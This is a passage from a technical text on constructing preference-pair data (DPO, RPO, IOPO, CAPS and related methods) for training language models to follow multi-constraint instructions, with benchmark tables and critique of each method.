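The benefit was small. Kim and colleagues report 16 comparisons on IFEval between tree search and rejection sampling, with the same number of pairs and the same scores for each side. Tree search won 11 and averaged about half a point higher across all 16. About four fifths of this advantage came from the four comparisons in which the two answers differed by exactly one constraint, where tree search averaged 1.5 points higher. In the other twelve, it averaged 0.1 points higher. This fits the explanation that unrelated differences do the most harm when the relevant difference is small.

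Tree search takes more compute than rejection sampling, and Kim and colleagues doubt that the gain usually justifies the extra complexity. With rejection sampling, results improved as the number of answers per prompt rose from 4 to 32, but not from 32 to 64. A developer with a program to check every constraint can therefore start with about 32 independent answers per prompt and keep the pairs with large gaps. Tree search is worth considering when only pairs with a gap of one are available.

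### Adding constraints one at a time

Ranking answers by soft constraints requires a judge model. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Mastery*, made the judge's task easier by adding constraints one at a time. They started from 1,500 simple requests and had GPT-4o write most of the constraints, up to five per request. After each addition, GPT-4o wrote a new answer, then judged whether this answer or the best one so far followed the longer instruction better. Each comparison produced a preference pair, and the better answer went on to the next round.

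Suppose the shop adds the refund rule to its request for a short, formal notice. The best notice so far doesn't mention refunds, because the request didn't include that rule when GPT-4o wrote it. The new notice does, so it will usually win. But if the new notice is too long, the judge may keep the old one. This can produce a mixed pair because the judge picks an overall winner and does not test for dominance.

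The judge's comparisons changed the ranking only slightly. On 100 requests whose answers experts had ranked, treating each newer answer as better put 74% of the answers in the same position as the experts did, and using the judge raised this to 79%. The judge's winners were still better for training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 51.7 on FollowBench before training, 51.0 after learning to imitate the newest answers, and 52.3 after learning to imitate the judge's winners.

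DPO on the judged pairs worked better still, and a curriculum helped a little more:

| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FollowBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 74.3 |
| DPO, mixed order | 53.1 | 78.4 |
| DPO, one to three constraints, then four and five | 54.6 | 78.5 |
| DPO, five separate stages | 49.6 | 76.7 |

The last row shows a curriculum with a separate stage for each number of constraints, which left the model worse on FollowBench than before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model overfits when the stages are too narrow. The gains on FollowBench were smaller for two other models, at 1.9 points for Mistral-7B and 1.5 for LLaMA2-13B. The Llama-3 model's score rose from 39.1 to 44.6 on instructions with five constraints but fell slightly on those with four, from 50.6 to 48.9.

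None of these answers came from the model being trained, so the pairs are off-policy. They also cost more than pairs built from the model's own samples, because GPT-4o writes the constraints and all the answers and does the judging. However, the method yields pairs for soft constraints without searching dozens of samples for a flawless answer. The rejected answer is often one that would be good if the instruction had one fewer constraint, and a developer can produce such answers directly.

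### Leaving a constraint out

In *MuSC*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the model split a complete instruction into its constraints, drop about 30% of them and rewrite the rest as a natural request. The model then answers both versions. Its answer to the full instruction becomes the chosen one, and its answer to the shortened instruction becomes the rejected one. In training, both answers appear under the full instruction.

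For the delivery notice, 30% of the constraints is about two. If the prompt omits the ban on apologies and the refund rule, the model will probably write something like Answer D, which apologises and leaves out the refund. Given the full instruction, it may write something like Answer C. The same model writes both notices, so the pair is on-policy, and no judge has to compare them.

However, MuSC does not check the labels. The model may break a visible constraint or meet a hidden one by accident. Many notices would stay under 80 words even without a limit. Suppose an instruction has six constraints, two of them hidden, and the model meets each hidden constraint 20% of the time. Treating the constraints as independent gives the following estimates.

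| Chance of meeting a visible constraint | Two ordinary answers: one dominates | Two constraints hidden: chosen answer dominates | Two constraints hidden: chosen answer meets fewer constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 46% | 37% | 14% |
| 95% | 39% | 77% | 2% |

For a weak model, hiding constraints produces fewer dominance pairs than ordinary sampling, because the two answers also differ on the four constraints visible in both versions. Hiding constraints saves the work of judging, but about one label in seven is wrong. For a strong model, it roughly doubles the number of dominance pairs, because it breaks the ties that are too common in ordinary sampling. Wrong labels are also rare. With either model, a developer can run the available checks on both answers and drop the pairs that fail.

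The method also works on individual tokens. A notice that breaks one constraint consists mostly of acceptable words, and ordinary DPO makes all of them less probable. MuSC gives each token a weight based on the model's uncertainty at that point, measured by the entropy $H$ of its prediction for the next token. If $x$ is the full instruction and $x'$ the shortened one, the weight is

$$w_t = \begin{cases} \min\big(2,\; H_t(x)/H_t(x')\big) & \text{in the chosen answer},\\ \min\big(2,\; H_t(x')/H_t(x)\big) & \text{in the rejected answer.} \end{cases}$$

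Suppose the entropy at some point is 2 with the full instruction and 1 with the shortened one. The token gets a weight of 2 in the chosen answer and 0.5 in the rejected answer. Training therefore pushes hardest towards chosen words where the full instruction leaves the model unsure, and hardest away from rejected words where it makes the model more certain. But entropy does not measure which word the model expects. A model that is certain it should not write "apologise" can have the same low entropy as one that is certain it should, so the weights are only a rough guide to where a constraint was broken.

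Huang and colleagues compared MuSC with methods that sample answers from the same model and judge them. The table shows the share of CFBench instructions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct followed in full, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length. In each cell, the first figure is for training on instructions the model wrote itself, and the second is for training on 2,000 existing instructions.

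| Source of the pairs | CFBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 21.1% |
| Own samples, judged by GPT-4 | 25% / 26% | 19.6% / 18.0% |
| Own samples, judged by the model itself in separate steps | 28% / 29% | 19.0% / 21.0% |
| MuSC, whole answers only | 28% / 30% | 21.5% / 21.0% |
| MuSC, with token weights | 32% / 30% | 23.9% / 23.7% |

When MuSC treated each answer as a whole, hiding constraints did about as well on CFBench as careful judging. The token weights raised the score by four points in one setting but not in the other. They helped more consistently on AlpacaEval, which tests general requests, and prevented some loss of other skills. With self-written instructions, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 59.2 to 56.7 without the weights and rose to 62.2 with them.

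A gap of two or three points between methods may mean little, because the paper gives CFBench results of both 30% and 34% for what appears to be the same trained model. The AlpacaEval score and average answer length are identical in both cases. The improvement over the untrained model is more reliable because it also appears in other models. On CFBench, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 21% to 32%, and the 32-billion-parameter version rose from 60% to 65%.

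Huang and colleagues also tried stronger ways of spoiling the instruction. Replacing constraints with their opposites or with unrelated constraints raised Llama's CFBench score to only 28%, compared with 34% for dropping them. They concluded that these replacements produce rejected answers that differ too much from the chosen ones. For the delivery notice, the opposite of the ban on apologising would be an instruction to apologise. The resulting notice might apologise at length, in a way the model never would by itself, so the model gains little from learning to avoid it.

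### Revising an answer as little as possible

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an influential source for the idea that the two answers should differ only where it matters. In its method, a stronger model improves an answer from the model in training with as few changes as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision the chosen one. Given Answer A, the stronger model would delete the apology and leave the refund, the date and the rest of the wording alone, which gives a dominance pair with a single relevant difference.

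D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four sets of pairs from the same 32,000 prompts, using GPT-4-turbo to revise or judge answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set and measured the change on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The overlap in the table is the share of all tokens in either answer that appear in both. They designed the APO-zero loss function to raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one, whereas DPO only has to widen the gap between them.

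| Pairs | Overlap | Best gain with DPO | Best gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer over the model's own | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two of the model's own answers, judged | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two answers from other models, judged | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| Stronger model's answer over the model's own | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

Revised pairs gave the best result with APO-zero, but with DPO they did much worse than ordinary judged pairs. On a later version of the test, the two kinds of pairs scored about the same with DPO, at 5.05 and 5.20 points. A developer who uses DPO therefore cannot assume that minimal revisions will beat the model's own samples. All of these figures come from the best of 18 saved versions of each model, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance.

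A likely reason for the weak DPO result is that the chosen answers contain GPT-4's wording, which the smaller model would rarely produce. The earlier delivery notice calculations showed that the DPO loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend choosing the loss according to whether the chosen answers are better than what the model already writes. Their revisions were meant to improve clarity, correctness and engagement in general, so the experiment does not directly test how well a model follows constraints.

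SPaR (self-play with tree-search refinement), published by Cheng, Liu and colleagues in 2024, applies revision to instructions with constraints. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, supplies answers and judgements for the initial training but is not used in the later rounds of self-play. In those rounds, one copy of the model writes an answer, and another identifies where the answer fails to follow the instruction and searches through possible revisions until one succeeds. The failed answer and its successful revision form the pair. Cheng and colleagues argue that separately sampled answers differ in expression and content in ways that distract from the constraint, and that revision removes many of these differences. Over several rounds, the model improves at both answering and revising. The main risk is that it misses a fault in its own answer or introduces a new one while revising.

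### Choosing the criterion first

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (CAPS; Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a quality criterion, such as "offer several varied alternatives", rather than from an instruction or an answer. A model writes requests for which the criterion should matter, and a pool of models writes 20 answers to each request. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scores every answer twice from 1 to 10, once for how well it meets the criterion and once, without being shown the criterion, for its general quality.

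CAPS first tests whether meeting the criterion goes with better answers. It splits the answers into those that score above 7 on the criterion and those that score below 7, and compares their general quality:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean quality of the high group} - \text{mean quality of the low group}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

CAPS keeps the request only if $d$ lies between 0.5 and 2. If notices that mention a refund average 8 for general quality, notices that omit it average 7, and the standard deviation is 1, then $d = 1$ and the request stays. A value near zero suggests the criterion is irrelevant to the request. A very high value suggests that the difference is too obvious for a model to learn much from, or that the scores vary too little for a reliable estimate.

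CAPS then examines individual pairs. With $\Delta_A$ as the gap on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ as the gap in general quality, it computes

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

and requires at least 0.6. If two notices are 6 points apart on the refund criterion and 2 points apart in general quality, the ratio is 1. If they are 2 points apart on the refund and 5 in general quality, the ratio is 0.4, and CAPS drops the pair because something other than the refund probably explains most of the difference. The chosen answer must also have the higher general score, by between 1 and 5 points.

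In one of the legal examples, a painter runs an unregistered studio that cannot repay a loan. Two answers both correctly conclude that the painter is personally liable, but one relies on a rule for registered companies. That answer gets a general score of 7 and a score of 5 for applying the right provision, while the other gets 9 on both. A general comparison would record only a mild preference, but CAPS also records that it came from the choice of provision.

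However, the ratio cannot show that the criterion caused the gap in quality. Suppose a notice with the refund is also much better written, and leads by 6 points on the criterion and 4 in general quality. The ratio is still 1, even if 3 of the 4 quality points come from the writing. CAPS ranks the remaining pairs by $\mathrm{AR} \times \Delta_B$, so among pairs with a ratio of 1, it ranks those with the largest overall difference highest. This partly works against the aim of changing only one thing.

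The method also suits general standards of quality better than arbitrary wishes. A judge that rewards warmth may give a higher general score to notices that contain an apology. If the request does not state the ban clearly, $d$ will be negative and CAPS will discard it, even though the shop wants no apologies. Because CAPS handles one criterion at a time, the preferred answer in a pair selected for the refund may be better on some of the other five constraints and worse on others. Wang and colleagues say that conflicts between independent objectives remain unresolved.

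### Whether 20,000 synthetic pairs beat 35,000 human ones

Wang and colleagues report that 20,000 CAPS pairs gave better results than 35,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3. They trained two models with DPO on each set.

| Model and pairs | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 82.3 | 25.7 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 | 84.5 | 32.3 | 66.5 | 59.0 |
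| Qwen3-8B, CAPS | 86.3 | 35.0 | 68.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 85.4 | 27.7 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 | 85.0 | 34.7 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, CAPS | 87.4 | 38.3 | 72.5 | 79.7 |

The figures support the claim for these two models and four tests. But Wang and colleagues extracted the 35,000 criteria in CAPS from HelpSteer3 itself, so CAPS got more value from human comparisons already paid for rather than replacing them. The two sets also contain different requests and answers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels.

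The advantage on explicit constraints is small. For the smaller model, the gap on IFEval is ten of 541 prompts, and each result comes from a single training run. The large gain is in creative writing, which is weak evidence about following complex instructions.

A more controlled experiment on Qwen3-8B used 5,000 of the extracted criteria. Training on 3,000 CAPS pairs gave the same IFBench score, 30.3, as training on 5,000 original HelpSteer3 pairs. With 6,500 CAPS pairs the score was 32.3, compared with 31.3 for 10,000 original pairs, and adding more CAPS pairs barely raised it further. Wang and colleagues call this improvement in efficiency moderate.

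The selection steps seem to help. From the same pool of answers, random pairs gave 29.7 on IFBench, pairs selected by the general score alone gave 31.7, those selected by the criterion score alone gave 31.0, and the full method gave 35.0. In law, where the criteria came from Chinese statutes and involved no human preference labels, random pairs lowered the score on a legal benchmark from 41.3 to 33.4, while CAPS raised it to 47.9. A fluent legal answer can easily be wrong, so random labelling often marks a wrong answer as preferred.

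Both scores come from the same judge model, which may make the same mistakes in both. When Wang and colleagues replaced the general judge with three other models on 50 pairs, the preference reversed in 2% to 8% of cases. That is reassuring, but the sample is small.

### Cost, fit and artificial answers

CAPS is expensive for a synthetic method. The medical version required about 900,000 answers and 5.4 million judge calls to produce roughly 2,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues estimate the cost at $1,600 to $1,900, or 80 to 95 cents per pair. The human labels for Skywork cost 10 to 70 cents each. The general version used ten requests for each of its 35,000 criteria. At the same price per request, it would have cost about $12,000 to $14,500, or 60 to 70 cents per pair. This is far below the $2.33 estimated earlier for one human label on a pair of long answers, but no cheaper than human labels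 on easy material.

One of the cheapest methods requires no new text. In *Limited Preference Data?* (2025), Tao, Du and Li create new pairs inside a reward model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before scoring it. A small network learns how these embeddings vary and slightly changes those of an existing pair to make a new one, which keeps the original label. This is much faster than generating and judging new answers. But no one can read the new "answers" or count their bullet points, and a small change that keeps the general preference may still affect whether an answer meets a constraint. The pairs can train only the reward model they came from, and they can't be used for DPO, which needs text.

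The other methods compare as follows.

| Method | Work for each instruction | Source of the answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 32 to 64 answers, each checked | Model in training | Unrelated differences |
| Tree search | Many partial answers, each completed several times | Model in training | Cost |
| Step-by-Step Mastery | One answer and one comparison per added constraint | GPT-4o | Off-policy answers |
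| MuSC | Two answers, plus shortening the instruction | Model in training | Unchecked labels |
| Contrastive revision | One answer and one revision | Model in training, then a stronger model | Reviser's style |
| CAPS | 20 answers and 120 judge calls per request | Several models | Cost, mixed pairs |

The last two methods pair answers from different models, which makes it easier for the model in training to learn differences in style instead of quality. In the fourth set of pairs in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-turbo wrote every chosen answer and the model in training wrote every rejected one. Imitating the chosen answers raised the model's score by up to 2.45 points, so those answers were useful, but DPO on the same pairs lowered its score by at least 5 points. The model could reduce the DPO loss by moving away from its own style, whether or not its answers improved.

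Pairing answers from a stronger and a weaker model does not always do harm. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 learned from pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. Both answers came from the same model family and neither came from the model being trained, so training may have targeted that model's own style less. No experiment here tests that explanation.

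A developer can check for artificial differences between preferred and rejected answers by training a simple classifier to identify the rejected one without the instruction. If the classifier succeeds because rejected notices are always less fluent or always end abruptly, the pairs need repair. The problem is harder to fix if it succeeds because rejected notices apologise. When the instruction bans apologies, those notices should be rejected, but a model trained only on such pairs may learn never to apologise. Better answers to the same instruction cannot correct this, so the training data also needs a request for which the notice with the apology is preferred.

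## Making pairs by changing the instruction

Making such a request takes one edit to the delivery notice. If the shop replaces "Do not apologise" with "Apologise for the delay", Answer A, which apologises and mentions the refund, meets all six constraints with its text unchanged. Answer B does neither, so it now breaks two constraints and A dominates it.

The same two notices can also form a pair with the preference reversed. If the shop keeps the ban on apologies and changes the last line to "If the order was prepaid, do not mention refunds", B meets every constraint and A breaks two.

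| Instruction | A meets | B meets | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: no apology, mention refunds if prepaid | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | Unclear |
| Apologise, mention refunds if prepaid | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | A |
| No apology, no mention of refunds if prepaid | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | B |

A model cannot fit both new pairs by always favouring apologies or A's style, because the better answer changes with the instruction.

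### Reversing the constraints that an answer breaks

Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO), from Huang and colleagues, makes this edit automatically. The model writes five answers to an instruction, and a judge model checks each answer against each constraint. RPO then takes any two answers that differ on at least one constraint. A language model replaces every constraint that the first answer breaks with its opposite, so the first answer meets the revised instruction and becomes the chosen one. RPO does the same for the second answer, which gives two pairs from two flawed answers.

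Changing the instruction removes the noise in mixed pairs. In the earlier example, one answer met the first four of six constraints and the other met the last three. Once the instruction asks for the opposite of the fifth and sixth, the first answer meets all six constraints and the second meets only the fourth. The first answer's lead grows from one constraint to five, the number on which the two answers differ.

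RPO trains on these pairs with the DPO loss under the edited instruction, but subtracts a margin $\gamma g$ inside the logistic function, where $g$ is the number of constraints on which the answers differ and $\gamma$ is 0.05. So pairs with more differences need a larger gap in probability to reach the same loss.

The instructions come from SysBank, a collection of 30,000 system prompts that GPT-4o-mini wrote by expanding short descriptions of real custom chatbots and adding constraints that suit each role. Huang and colleagues used only about 2,500 of these prompts for training. GPT-4o-mini played both user and chatbot to produce 2,440 conversations of up to five turns, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the answers for the pairs.

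The table shows average scores on SysBench and on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to conversations of three turns.

| Model | SysBench: before | DPO | RPO | Multi-IF: before | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

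On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RPO beat DPO by 4.6 points on SysBench and 2.5 on Multi-IF. Without the margin, RPO led by 2.9 and 1.5 points, so reversal accounts for roughly 60% of the gain and the margin for the rest. RPO also did less damage to other skills. DPO lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 87.5 to 84.3, while RPO raised it slightly to 88.1.

One baseline deletes constraints instead of reversing them and trains with KTO, which uses single answers labelled good or bad. Huang and colleagues took the best answer to each instruction and removed the constraints it broke from the instruction, then took the worst answer and removed the constraints it met. This baseline scored 63.3 on SysBench, well below RPO, and 68.8 on Multi-IF, only 0.4 points below RPO. The two methods also use different losses, so the comparison does not show whether reversal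 is better than deletion.

### Comparing two instructions at once

The idea of learning from changes to the instruction is older than RPO. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, proposed input-output preference optimisation, in which each training item contains two instructions and two answers. Answer $y_1$ fits instruction $x_1$, answer $y_2$ fits $x_2$, and neither fits the other instruction. To write the objective briefly, let

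$$s_{ij} = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)}$$

be the score of answer $j$ under instruction $i$. The loss rewards the two matching combinations and penalises the two mismatched ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IOPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_{11} + s_{22} - s_{12} - s_{21}\big)\right].$$

Zhang and colleagues describe this as learning two kinds of preference. On the output side, the right answer should beat the wrong one under each instruction, which gives $(s_{11} - s_{12}) + (s_{22} - s_{21})$. On the input side, each answer should score higher under its own instruction than under the other, which gives $(s_{11} - s_{21}) + (s_{22} - s_{12})$. The two sums have the same four terms in a different order. IOPO differs from DPO on the same two pairs because it adds the two output-side differences before applying the logistic function, whereas DPO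 applies the function to each difference separately.

Adding the two leads first cancels any preference that ignores the instruction. Suppose a model favours A's style by 3 points whatever the shop asks for. A's lead then counts as +3 under the instruction that A fits and −3 under the one that B fits. These sum to zero, so the style preference has no effect on the IOPO loss. But a large lead under one instruction can hide a mistake under the other. If the leads are +5 and −3, the IOPO loss is only 0.13, although the model still prefers the wrong answer under the second instruction. DPO would give that second pair a loss of about 3.05.

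The training data, called TRACE, contain 119,345 instructions with an average of 4.4 constraints. Qwen2-72B-Instruct expanded simple public instructions, answered the expanded versions and rated the answers, and only those with full marks were kept. To make the second instruction for IOPO, the same model added, deleted or revised constraints so that the first answer no longer complied. It then wrote and rated an answer to the new version. People checked the 1,042 test instructions but not the training set.

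Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives IOPO's average lead, in percentage points, over DPO and over supervised training, which imitates the good answers.

| Test | Lead over supervised training | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 8.15 | 2.18 |
| IFEval, CFBench and ComplexBench | 5.91 | 2.83 |

Most of the improvement over supervised training therefore comes from using preferences at all, which DPO also does. The paper's conclusion gives the last figure as 3.13, but the results average to 2.83. IOPO's lead over DPO is also uneven, at about 6 points on IFEval and only 1.3 on the other two outside benchmarks. Part of the IFEval lead on Llama comes from DPO lowering the original model's strict score from 74.3 to 71.5, while IOPO raised it to 78.2.

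In an ablation, removing the input side lowered the average over all tests by 1.5 points for Qwen and 1.4 for Llama. As the algebra suggests, this reduced version is DPO on the pairs from both instructions. It still beat the ordinary DPO baseline, which used a single instruction and a deliberately worse answer, by 1.3 and 1.1 points. Roughly half of IOPO's gain over DPO thus comes from the altered instructions and half from adding the two leads.

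IOPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO, and training took 34 hours, compared with 26 for DPO. A simplified version that drops half of the objective needs about 1.5 times DPO's memory and scores only 0.48 points lower than full IOPO.

A program can also write the second instruction. *Multi-Level Aware Preference Learning* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2025) starts from answers that people had ranked in OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations. A program measures an answer and writes constraints that the answer meets or breaks. For a 35-word answer, it could add "at least 20 words" to one copy of the request and "at least 60 words" to another. The model should then score the answer higher with the first copy than with the second.

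The method also compares whole preference pairs. Let $x$ be the original request and $x^{+}$ the same request with constraints that the chosen answer meets and the rejected answer does not all meet. The chosen answer's lead should be larger under $x^{+}$, so the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\big[r(x^{+},y_c) - r(x^{+},y_r)\big] - \big[r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big]\Big).$$

A matching term reduces the preferred answer's lead when the added constraints favour the rejected answer. It need not reverse the preference, so it can preserve the human judgement of overall quality. M-LIFT, a competing method that Sun and colleagues adapted from work on length limits, can reverse human labels when it adds constraints. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Qwen2-7B scored 6.99 with M-LIFT, 7.22 with the new method and 7.26 with ordinary DPO.

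On IFEval, Qwen2-7B followed 57.5% of prompts in full after this training, compared with 49.3% after DPO on the original pairs. Training only on comparisons of instructions for the same answer gave 56.3%, and training only on comparisons between pairs gave 54.0%. However, the DPO baseline was not trained on any of the added constraints. M-LIFT was, and it also reached 56.3%, so having constraints in the data may matter more here than how instructions are compared. A program could check every added constraint, so the experiment does not cover tone or other soft constraints.

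### Instructions whose correct answers overlap

Opposites are the simplest change to an instruction, but users often want something in between. A shop might raise its word limit from 80 to 120, in which case a notice of 70 words is still correct. Li and colleagues include such cases in their pairs by controlling how the correct answers to the old and new instructions relate:

| Relation to "at most 80 words" | New limit | Notices that fit both |
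|---|---|---|
| New limit is wider | At most 120 words | Up to 80 words |
| New limit is narrower | At most 50 words | Up to 50 words |
| Limits overlap | 60 to 120 words | 60 to 80 words |
| Limits exclude each other | More than 80 words | None |

In the third case, notices of 40 and 70 words both beat one of 100 words under the old limit, while notices of 70 and 100 words both beat the one of 40 under the new limit. Because the 70-word notice wins under both limits, the model has to learn where each limit lies and cannot just switch its preference whenever the wording changes.

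Li and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.1 to edit the instructions and write the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on 12,000 such pairs, made from 433 of the IFEval prompts, and tested it on the other 108. The trained model fully followed 90.7% of the test prompts, up from 71.2%. AutoIF, which samples answers and checks them with code, reached 74.1%.

This result looks better than it is because the training and test prompts came from the same benchmark. When the pairs came from the training prompts of IFBench, a harder benchmark with different constraints, the IFEval score was 82.2%. The model trained on IFEval also did much worse on altered versions of the instructions, following 62.5% to 68.8% of them, although this was 9 to 18 points better than before training. DeepSeek's answers also contributed to the gain. In an online version, where the model wrote its own answers in each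 round, the IFEval score rose only to 76.9%.

The ablation supports using several relations. Leaving out the mutually exclusive limits lowered the IFEval score from 90.7% to 82.9%, and leaving out any other relation lowered it to between 84.3% and 85.9%. These reduced versions differ by only about three of the 108 test prompts, so the results do not reliably show which relation matters most.

### Dropping constraints

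Some methods change the instruction only to produce a bad answer. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends MuSC, which hides constraints from the model when it writes the answer to be rejected. STAIF produces three rejected answers to each instruction: one from a version without half of the soft constraints, one from a version without any of them, and one from a version that inverts them all. For the delivery notice, the last version might ask for a casual tone. In training, all the answers appear under the original instruction, so the model is never trained to follow the inverted one.

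The loss compares the chosen answer $y_c$ with all three rejected answers at once, using the probability

$$P = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + \sum_{k=1}^{3} e^{r(x,y_k)}}.$$

With a single rejected answer, this is the Bradley–Terry rule. A second stage uses GRPO to train the model on the hard constraints. The reward is the share of these constraints that an answer meets.

The data consist of 31,088 instructions, 70% in Chinese and 30% in English, with an average of 7.8 constraints each. The table gives the share of instructions that Qwen2.5-7B followed in full.

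| Training | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 24.4% | 44% |
| DPO on the same data | 78.1% | 35.2% | 45% |
| First stage, one rejected answer | 76.3% | 34.0% | 43% |
| First stage, three rejected answers | 79.4% | 38.4% | 46% |
| Second stage only | 80.2% | 37.8% | 45% |
| Both stages | 87.0% | 44.2% | 51% |

Using three rejected answers instead of one raised scores by 3 to 4 points, but Hong and colleagues did not test dropping and inverting separately. Inverting worked less well than dropping in the MuSC experiments, so the inverted version may contribute little. The full method's lead over DPO also includes the effect of the second stage. The size of that lead is unclear, because the running text gives an average of 17.0 points on CFBench for this model, whereas the results table gives 4.3. All the results come from single runs.

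In reinforcement learning, deleting constraints can turn failed answers into successes, so the model can learn even from a group in which every answer fails. Hindsight instruction replay (HiR), introduced in *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), deletes the constraints that a failed answer broke and trains on the same answer again under the shorter instruction. Answer A scores 0 under the original delivery instruction and 1 once the ban on apologies is deleted, which points to the ban as the cause of the failure.

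The model writes six answers to each instruction, and the method replays two failures. It selects them by adding the model's uncertainty while writing the answer, which favours variety, to the share of constraints that the answer met. The weight on the share of constraints met grows by 5% per training step, doubling about every 14 steps, so selection gradually shifts from favouring varied failures to favouring those that came close to success.

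Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 16,000 queries that each had more than five constraints. Most of the queries came from public datasets. The table shows the share of instructions followed in full, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Reward only for full compliance | Reward for each constraint met | Random failures replayed | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 50.7% | 51.4% | 53.2% | 55.0% |
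| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 60.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 65.9% | 66.6% | 68.0% | 69.0% |

Replaying random failures raised the average by 2 to 3.5 points over the same all-or-nothing reward without replay, and selecting the failures carefully added another 1 to 2. Most of the gain therefore comes from shortening the instruction. Replay also gave better results than partial credit, which suggests that training benefits from information about which constraints an answer met, not just how many. The improvement over the untrained models is less informative, because one of the seven benchmarks, MulDimIF, comes from a project that also supplied training queries. On that benchmark, the Llama model's score rose from 35.8% to 84.9%.

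### Whether the edited requests make sense

Reversal cannot produce a contradictory instruction if the checks and edits are correct, because the chosen answer meets every constraint in the instruction, but both steps can go wrong. Huang and colleagues had annotators examine 500 reversed constraints from their training data. The annotators rated 85.2% as perfect, 4.0% as slightly wrong but acceptable and 8.4% as unacceptable, and found that the other 2.4% had no opposite, such as "The target audience is high school girls".

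A common error is to replace a rule with a different one instead of its exact opposite. The model turned "Replies must end with an exclamation mark" into "Replies must end with a period", so a reply that ends with a question mark breaks both. It also turned a rule to encourage users who mention failed attempts into a rule to criticise them. An answer that did neither would become the chosen answer to the new instruction without following it.

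Numerical constraints cause a milder problem. The prompt for the reversing model gives "at most three" as the opposite of "at least three", although an answer with exactly three meets both. The chosen answer still complies, but the rejected one may too, in which case the pair doesn't contrast following the constraint with breaking it.

The judge's errors do more harm under reversal than under deletion. Suppose the judge wrongly decides that Answer A is informal. The reversed instruction then requires an informal notice, which A is not, whereas deletion removes the tone requirement and leaves A compliant. Suppose also that an answer meets each of six constraints 75% of the time, and that the same hypothetical judge as before catches 80% of violations and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the errors are independent and reversals fail as often as in the audit, the chosen answer fully complies with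 about 50% of the reversed instructions and 74% of the shortened ones. Many of the pairs in which it doesn't fully comply still rank the answers correctly, because the two answers usually differ on several constraints.

A correct reversal can also produce a request that hardly anyone would make. One example in Huang and colleagues' appendix turns a rule to clarify the topic before answering into one to keep the topic vague so that users do not understand the rating criteria. The audit measured whether reversals were accurate, so a request like this could pass. Some reversals would be harmful. The same paper mentions a medical chatbot that must advise users with heart attack symptoms to seek professional help. If an answer omits this advice, reversing the rule would train the model to withhold it on request. Developers should exclude constraints on safety and factual accuracy from reversal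 and use revised answers for them instead.

### Whether the model learns what users ask for

Training a model on even the natural opposite of a constraint may teach it little about the original. Huang and colleagues assume that learning a constraint is not fundamentally different from learning its opposite. That is plausible for including or omitting an apology, but much less so for "exactly 80 words". Almost every text satisfies "any length except 80 words", so following that instruction gives the model no practice in writing exactly 80.

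RPO also needs at least one sampled answer to meet each constraint. If all five delivery notices apologise, every edited instruction requires an apology and every answer contains one, so the ban on apologising never appears in training and the model cannot learn it from these pairs. If the model obeys the ban 20% of the time and its answers are independent, this happens for about a third of such instructions. It happens more often when the model repeats its mistakes. IOPO avoids this problem by starting from an answer that already received full marks, but it needs a stronger model to write that answer.

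Deletion may instead strengthen the habit that caused the original failure. Without the ban on apologies, the request is still natural and Answer A is an acceptable reply, but HiR rewards the whole answer, including an apology that nobody asked for. HiR also trains on the original instruction, so the model still receives a low score for apologising when the user has forbidden it. RPO lacks this safeguard because it trains only on instructions that its chosen answer satisfies.

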